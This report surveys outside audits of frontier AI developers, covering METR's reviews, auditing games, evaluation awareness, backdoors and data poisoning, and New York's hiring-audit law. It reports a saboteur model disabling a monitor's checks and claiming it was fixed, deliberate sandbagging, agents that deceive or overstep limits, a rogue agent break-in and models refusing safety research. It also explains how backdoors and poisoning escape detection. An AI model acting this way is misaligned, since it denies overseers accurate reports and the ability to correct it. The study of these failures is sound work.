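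Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state, with every finding, the model version, safety settings and form of deployment on which it depends, and that the finding lapse or go back for review when one of these changes materially. Auditors would re-examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after each major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change daily. Deciding which changes are material is difficult because AI assessors, unlike accountants, have not agreed on thresholds, so for now the parties have to set their own in each contract.

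## What outside assessors have done at leading AI companies

Developers seldom let outsiders see much beyond the model itself. The most detailed public accounts of outside assessments come from METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether AI models could act dangerously on their own. These accounts mostly cover how a model behaves or how well a company has argued that the model is safe.

### Practice at the end of 2025

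Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 along seven dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale and independence. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, so they know the field from the inside but also have a stake in its growth.

Developers publish a "system card" with most new models, but the cards often omit the outside assessors' methods and sometimes their names. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside testing without naming the testers. Assessors mostly had black-box access, which rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. Mundane problems also made the tests less rigorous. A developer might update the model during a test, or limit queries so tightly that the assessor could not finish. Developers often declined to promise that they would not train on the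 test questions.

Assessors had few shared standards. Each negotiated a confidential contract with the company, so regulators and the public rarely knew what the two sides had agreed to leave out. Each assessment was done once and covered a single point in time. The survey found no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety and security culture.

Participation was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic worked with outside assessors regularly, while Meta, Mistral and xAI did so less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that a third party had tested before release. The whole field probably employed a few hundred people full time. Assessors needed a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, which gave them a reason to soften criticism.

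### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their four levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust. A higher level does not mean that the company is safer, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its precautions are poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
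|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, some internal documents, a few key staff | Most of what the company says |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some internals of the main systems, records of decisions and incidents, staff from several departments | That the sampled parts are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
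| 3, high | Several years | Everything relevant, including weights and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring equipment works and nobody has colluded to defeat it |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and short-notice inspections | Very little, apart from the absence of entirely new ways to cheat |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's tests and check whether managers followed the release procedure. At level 3, the auditor could confirm that the company had not secretly carried out a large training run. Level 4 draws on arms control and is meant to satisfy a reader who assumes the company will cheat if it can.

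The survey put the best existing work at level 1. In the deepest pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of, assessors had used an API, read the model's written reasoning, tried versions with the refusals removed, seen a few internal documents and interviewed one employee. They relied on the company's private assurances for everything else. The paper counts METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic among the first level 1 audits. Three METR employees co-wrote the paper, but the rating is not flattering to METR, and METR's own description of the review supports it.

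Auditors cannot yet reach levels 3 and 4, for three reasons. They would have to know that nothing important was missing, yet an employee can quickly switch off a safety feature or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The information they would need to rule this out is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Their conclusions would also have to stay true between visits. Possible remedies include paying rewards to whistleblowers and tracking all of a company's computing power, so that a hidden training run would show up as unexplained use. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if serious investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

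### METR's three reviews of Anthropic's arguments

An assessor can review a company's argument for its own safety or build an independent argument. A reviewer looks for weak steps and missing evidence, but the company has already chosen the question. METR has published three such reviews about Anthropic.

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. A small team read the unredacted report, a critique by another team at Anthropic, and sample data from the company's tests. The reviewers also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that the reviewers had seen the model's raw reasoning and not a summary.

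To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, and METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

One of METR's follow-up questions did expose a mistake. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model penalised for suspicious reasoning during training may learn not to write it down. Anthropic had said that it put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

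METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought the company was too confident that Opus 4 could not conceal simple harmful reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication but changed nothing.

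The second review was quicker. Anthropic shared its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, answered more than two dozen questions, and received the finished review on 4 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two main objections. It doubted that Anthropic's behavioural tests would have caught every serious kind of misconduct, partly because a model may recognise a test, and it saw little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone.

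METR had some evidence from its own software tasks, where it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic provided more evidence in private answers. For example, it said that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but that a basic human review of those tasks had found nothing more worrying than in the rest.

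Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommends reading the review of the original (METR, 2026). This is sensible because a review of the revised report would not show how many problems Anthropic had missed by itself.

The third review, published in May, examined the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely",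 defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 employees gave that answer, the results would be consistent with a chance of 1 per cent or 49 per cent.

Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen higher answers. After contacting them to clarify, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. It accepted the conclusion, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

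The other evidence came from METR's own tests and from months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a risky field of science. The March review also relied on public use. Public use provides reasonable evidence about a model already on the market, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. The only redaction was in the March review, where a passage was rephrased because it revealed too much about how the company trained Opus 4.6. Still, all three published reviews accept Anthropic's conclusion, and readers cannot rule out that a harsher one would have stayed private.

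### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI gave its outside reviewers a narrower task in 2025, when it was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Because criminals would be able to train such a model further, OpenAI did so itself to see how dangerous it could become in biology, chemistry and hacking. It then asked METR and others to review its methods rather than run their own tests, which OpenAI says would have meant repeating a great deal of expensive training.

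According to METR (2025), the reviewers read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of an older model (o4-mini). They then met the researchers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counts eight, apparently because it considers one only partly addressed. OpenAI added biology protocols with deliberate errors to its training data, and reran all its models on a corrected version of a test that had overstated their performance. METR also made an urgent request for clear criteria for when a model's abilities count as "High", the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, fixed in advance,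 for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's account. It asked METR to delete a reference to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. But the deleted passage concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, which was the main point still in dispute.

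### METR's own risk assessment of four companies

In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own argument about whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The report covers the companies' internal use of AI from 16 February to 16 March and isn't tied to any product release.

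Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were weaker at stealth and at judging how an opponent would act.

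To assess agents' motives, METR looked at real incidents, some of which companies had reported privately, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, either to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

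METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months. The break-in at Hugging Face that July, in which OpenAI's agents worked together, suggests the warning was justified.

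The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But METR made other concessions. A company could leave the project without outsiders knowing, at any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

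METR disclosed all this itself, and attributed some of it to its need for good working relationships. It also receives model access and free usage from the companies it assesses. A reader can therefore reasonably trust the main conclusion, which METR stands by, but cannot tell from the report which of the four companies is the most careful. The executive summary also does not describe any change that a company made as a result.

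### Testing by the British and American governments

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation get deeper access than most assessors when they test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two bodies have sometimes seen a model's written reasoning and internal documents. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, far more than any private assessor. The American centre is much smaller.

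In 2025 the American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer it was using. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. The British institute found in its tests that earlier Claude models were especially prone to refusing to take part in AI safety research. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much less prone to this, and privately told METR why.

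Outsiders usually learn of such findings from the developers. The British institute publishes more than most governments, but reports on individual tests remain rare, so it is hard to say how long a typical test lasts or how often the testers' advice changes a release. The institutes produce their own evidence, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report, but their publications on leading companies mostly cover models and safeguards and seldom cover management.

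### Work since August 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate what its agents had done. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to events between 7 and 13 July, although the activity had begun earlier and continued later. They could not query the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

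There were far too many transcripts for people to read, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. They noticed that the AI-written descriptions of the agents' conduct were sometimes too favorable. Future investigators of large incidents will probably face the same difficulty, and would benefit from using a model from a different developer.

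Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had no comparable outside check. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, can request an external review but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

By early December none of the six companies in the White House accord seemed to have publicly named its auditor. Firms that audit ordinary computer security are interested in the work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules on the accord's audits, as Desai does, so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. The choice of auditor will affect what gets examined. A security firm would know how to check who can copy a model's weights but might struggle to judge whether the model deceives its users. METR would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

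### Who looked at information security?

| Case | The company's control over publication | What the assessors examined about security |
|---|---|---|
| First sabotage review, October 2025 | Anthropic checked the text | Whether the model might leak secrets or copy itself |
| Second sabotage review, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | Whether the model might copy itself; a brief comment on protection against insiders |
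| Automated research review, May 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies approved the use of their own information | Whether AI agents could get past security and monitoring |
| gpt-oss review, 2025 | OpenAI approved the text | Nothing about OpenAI's own security |
| Government testing | Mostly unknown | Flaws in a product, in at least one case |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | OpenAI could redact it | What the agents did during one week of a break-in |

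Most of these cases touch on security, but none seems to have tested whether a thief or a dishonest employee could take a company's weights. The assessors mainly treated the AI as the possible intruder. In the March review, Anthropic argued that its protections against insiders would also restrain Claude. METR mostly agreed, but noted that a model working across the company probably has more openings to exploit than any one employee. METR reviewed a written argument and did not test the protections. Theft of the weights was not a concern for gpt-oss, because OpenAI was releasing them publicly.

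A company could therefore have gone through any of these assessments without being asked whether its engineers keep model weights on their laptops. Leading developers hire conventional security auditors, but Brundage and colleagues find that security problems specific to AI get much less outside attention.

### The dispute over access

Developers have good reasons to limit what assessors see. Weights, training methods and security plans are what a rival or foreign spy would most want, and each additional person who sees them could leak them. An assessor who works for several competitors may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Privacy rules also restrict some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

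Assessors reply that they can say little that is useful when their access is limited. METR's experience at Anthropic supports them. Outsiders testing the model through an API could not have discovered the pressure on its reasoning, the incomplete scan or the miscounted survey answer. The access also helped Anthropic, because METR withdrew or downgraded several objections after reading private explanations. If a developer shares nothing, such objections remain even where it has a good answer.

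Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of leaks, several of them borrowed from other industries:

- Auditors read the most sensitive papers on the company's premises, or on monitored computers that the company lends them.
- A restricted team sees the secrets and takes no part in decisions where they would create a conflict of interest, as happens when one company considers buying another.
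- Several auditors each examine a different part of the company, so that none of them learns everything.
- Tests run in a sealed computing environment. The auditor cannot copy the model, and the company cannot see the questions.
- Contracts and professional bodies punish auditors who leak.

Some of these are already in use. Anthropic at first limited its 2025 draft to a small group within METR, and later let the group share information with METR's other core staff. OpenAI brought the Hugging Face investigators to its offices. Sealed environments are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, built with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

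Each precaution has a drawback. Auditors who may read a document only on site have less time with it. The Illinois law also lets a developer forbid them to take notes away, which makes it harder for them to check their work later. When several teams each audit part of a company, they are more likely to miss a problem that spans two parts. Brundage and colleagues propose that, as in financial auditing, an auditor who is refused all access should draw an adverse conclusion unless the company can justify the refusal. They also propose that a neutral party settle disputes quickly, so that a company could not delay until the model was on sale.

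None of this stops a company from blocking a finding because it is embarrassing. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove confidential material from a review but not veto the whole review.

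## Experiments and theory on whether an audit can find a hidden fault

METR doubted that Anthropic's behavioural tests would have caught every serious kind of misconduct. Testing ordinary models cannot settle such a doubt, because nobody knows what faults they contain. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which a red team trains a fault into a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the red team knows the fault, the researchers can score the audit.

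### The hidden-objective game

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how developers score a model instead of doing what they wanted. Four teams of human auditors with different levels of access investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

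Skilled people can therefore uncover a model's hidden goal, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. The red team also didn't include any sound models, so no team could lose by wrongly reporting a fault in one. A team can't repeat the same game because it knows the answer after the first round.

AI agents can play the auditing game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internal signals and for searching its training data were key to winning. An outside assessor with black-box access has neither kind of tool. Anthropic had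 used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it hides its abilities in a test. If the hidden ability is dangerous, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran on this problem.

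The red team prepared five models. Without a secret cue, two scored well below their real ability on at least one test. The other three were sound. To mislead the auditors, the red team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. One sound model was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model performing badly.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal signals, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three sound models was sandbagging, and the only model they would have released was sandbagging.

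In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, catching the sandbagging model they had missed and clearing one sound model. But they became less sure about the sandbagging model they had caught before.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now to remove any sandbagging. That would be enough for many audits, since an auditor who wants to know whether a model can write attack code doesn't need to know why it underperformed. But the auditor has to be able to fine-tune the model, which few outside assessors can do.

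The auditors also had classifiers to detect deception from the models' internal signals. These correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests but also reacted to the harmless double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

The game involved one small team of auditors, who ran out of time. Later analysis suggested that with more training runs they would probably have caught the second sandbagging model and cleared another sound one. The poor score may therefore be due as much to the deadline as to the methods. In an earlier trial round against simpler models, reading the answers and trying different prompts mostly worked.

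### Does more access help?

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into copies of an open model in four ways, which made 56 models. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

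| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 per cent |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, the automated auditing tool | 30.9 per cent |
| Chat, plus one of three special ways of prompting the model | 34.5 to 35.0 per cent |
| The same, with another AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6 to 58.0 per cent |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3 per cent |

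The best tools needed only black-box access. They worked because a second AI model suggested a variety of things to try, which the investigator was bad at doing itself. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

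This does not refute Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the internals. It also could not fine-tune the models, which helped most in the sandbagging game. Black-box methods can also fail completely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors using these methods never found a model's hidden loyalty until they knew whom it served.

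The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a model with a naturally occurring fault would resemble, so a tool's success rate in one game poorly predicts how well it will do in a real audit.

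### Evidence that gets lost, and false alarms

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs on its own models before release. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. When asked to repair a failing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the monitor was fixed.

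An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then spent up to two hours reviewing the results and correctly identified all five models, three of which were saboteurs. The agent's own report identified only one of the saboteurs. The agent had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. An auditor who receives only a developer's summary could miss a fault that is obvious in the full records.

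The saboteurs were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage, such as work that looks like an honest mistake, to be much harder to catch.

Too many findings can also hide a fault. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, asked GPT-6 Astra to audit models that predict how stroke patients will fare. These models are far simpler than a chatbot, and GPT-6 Astra could see only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. However, 60 per cent of the reported problems that the researchers could check failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of those that failed were real but small, but the researchers could not find 15 per cent of the checkable problems in the model at all.

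GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written with those kinds in mind found every flaw. Liu and Yang therefore suggest having a program check each reported problem before a person reads it.

False alarms matter more in practice than in most auditing games, because serious hidden faults may be rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have one, and an audit flags 90 per cent of these but also 20 per cent of the sound models. It will flag 45 faulty models and 190 sound ones, so fewer than one in five flagged models will be faulty.

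### How far do planted faults resemble real ones?

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant a fault through brief extra training, which can leave clear traces inside the model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The sandbagging models that were unlocked with one correct answer may also have been easier to unlock than a model that developed sandbagging on its own.

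In other respects, a planted fault may be harder to find than a natural one. The UK red team chose its models and tests to defeat the auditors, which a dishonest developer might do but an honest one would not. It also trained the models to underperform without first reasoning about it. A model that sandbagged without being deliberately trained to might state its plan in its reasoning, and an auditor who could see that reasoning might catch it.

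Auditors in these games know that the model may hide a fault, so they will keep looking after the first day, whereas an auditor with 50 clients and a fixed fee may not. The games therefore measure what motivated auditors can do. They also concern faults in a model's behaviour, so they don't show whether an auditor would find the copied weights on the engineers' laptops.

### Models that recognise a test

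Anyone who evaluates a model also faces the problem of evaluation awareness, which is that the model may recognise it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote during one test, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure how well models can recognise tests, not how often they think about tests unprompted.

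Developers' own reports show that models say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 states that the rate of such comments rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more of them than Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic attributed this more to how the newer model refused requests than to a large change in its reasoning. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend.

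A model may also detect more than its written output shows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that the internal signals of all six distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones.

Evaluation awareness weakens a clean result, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the test. More trials don't solve this. The 3,000 clean tasks in the email-assistant example put an upper limit on the failure rate only for tasks like those in the test, so they put no limit on the failure rate in real use if the assistant can tell test tasks from customers' real mail. A test can also overstate the failure rate, since a model may misbehave because it has worked out that nobody will get hurt.

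Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's real behaviour, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment for a similar reason.

It is less clear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. The same paper cites a 2026 study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Other researchers have altered the internal signals linked to test recognition and seen safety-related behaviour change. Anthropic fellows gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code, which raised a measure of the audit's realism from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent but did not significantly change how often models cheated.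 That is mildly reassuring, but at 32.8 per cent the models may still have had plenty of clues that they were being tested.

### A backdoor that no efficient tester can find

In all these games the auditors might have won with better methods. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no practical method exists. They imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The model passes all the bank's tests, but the firm keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get the model to approve an application by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

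Their first theorem covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and a tester who can only query it. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Digital signatures depend on these functions. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

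Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism, so reading the weights might reveal that somebody had added it. Even then, an efficient tester could not find an input that triggers it. This is the strongest argument against relying on black-box tests when the developer might be dishonest.

In the second theorem, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but the result covers only two simple kinds of network. Each has a single hidden layer, which the trainer sets at random instead of adjusting it to the data. No efficient tester can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one, provided that certain computational problems are hard. For one kind of network, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the other, the problem is to detect a particular kind of faint pattern hidden in random data. The dishonest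 trainer can use the prescribed method and data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

Neither theorem shows that a backdoor in a modern language model would be undetectable to an auditor who has the weights. The second proof depends on knowing how the weights of a clean model are distributed. Nobody can yet describe this distribution mathematically for a large trained network, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls doing so an open problem. Researchers have used a much stronger cryptographic tool to extend the theory to language models, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes that tool as still impractical. The theorems concern a trainer who hides a backdoor on purpose, and do not imply that accidental faults are hard to find or that any developer has planted a backdoor.

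An auditor may be able to prevent a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer followed an agreed method. This would take much more computation than ordinary training, and it is harder to arrange when the client also depends on the trainer's expertise to choose the method. They also show that adding random noise to a model's inputs can disable a backdoor, provided the client knows roughly how large the triggering changes are.

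### What 250 documents mean for checking training data

An outsider without access to the training program may also be able to plant a backdoor by putting documents where a developer will collect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this takes by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

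Two hundred and fifty documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, though 100 were not. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The number of documents needed might differ for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters, or for subtler attacks, since gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach.

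A fixed number of poisoned documents is hard for an auditor to find by sampling a large set of training data. If the auditor picks a share *f* of the documents at random, the chance of missing all 250 is about (1 − *f*)^250. To reduce this chance to 5 per cent, *f* must be about 1.2 per cent. For the largest model in the experiment, that is roughly 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take one person most of a working lifetime or longer to read. The auditor would also have to recognise a poisoned document.

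The Chinese standard calls for people to check at least 4,000 text items. If the documents in that model's training data were all about as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million, and a sample of 4,000 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including a poisoned one. Even if it did, the data would probably pass, because the standard requires only 96 per cent of the items to be acceptable. Software can scan all the data, but it finds only what it has been programmed to detect. Records of where each document came from may be more useful, because they let an auditor concentrate on sources that outsiders could have edited.

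## What happened under earlier audit mandates

The auditors in those experiments were trying hard to find a fault. But under most audit laws, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and it may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one. Outside checks have been compulsory for hiring software, social media, privacy, pollution and company accounts for long enough to provide some evidence of their results.

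### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or selects job applicants, since July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 25 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.83. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure.

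For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check that decision, so they can't tell whether a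 missing report is a breach. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study's sample came from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to, say, warehouse jobs.

The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation.

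A good ratio can also be misleading when demographic data are missing. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and many lacked such data. In the example above, suppose another 80 applicants did not state their sex and the tool advanced eight of them. If all 80 were women, the true rate for women would be 58 out of 280, or about 21 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.69. The city keeps no public archive of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues also found that some employers or auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

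### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some concerned the auditor's independence, and others concerned the data or where the company had posted the results. The department looked only at companies that had published something, so its review could not have caught employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

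The department otherwise waited for complaints, and very few came. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's helpline, 75 per cent of the calls did not reach the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call routing would be of limited help, because applicants seldom know whether software contributed to their rejection.

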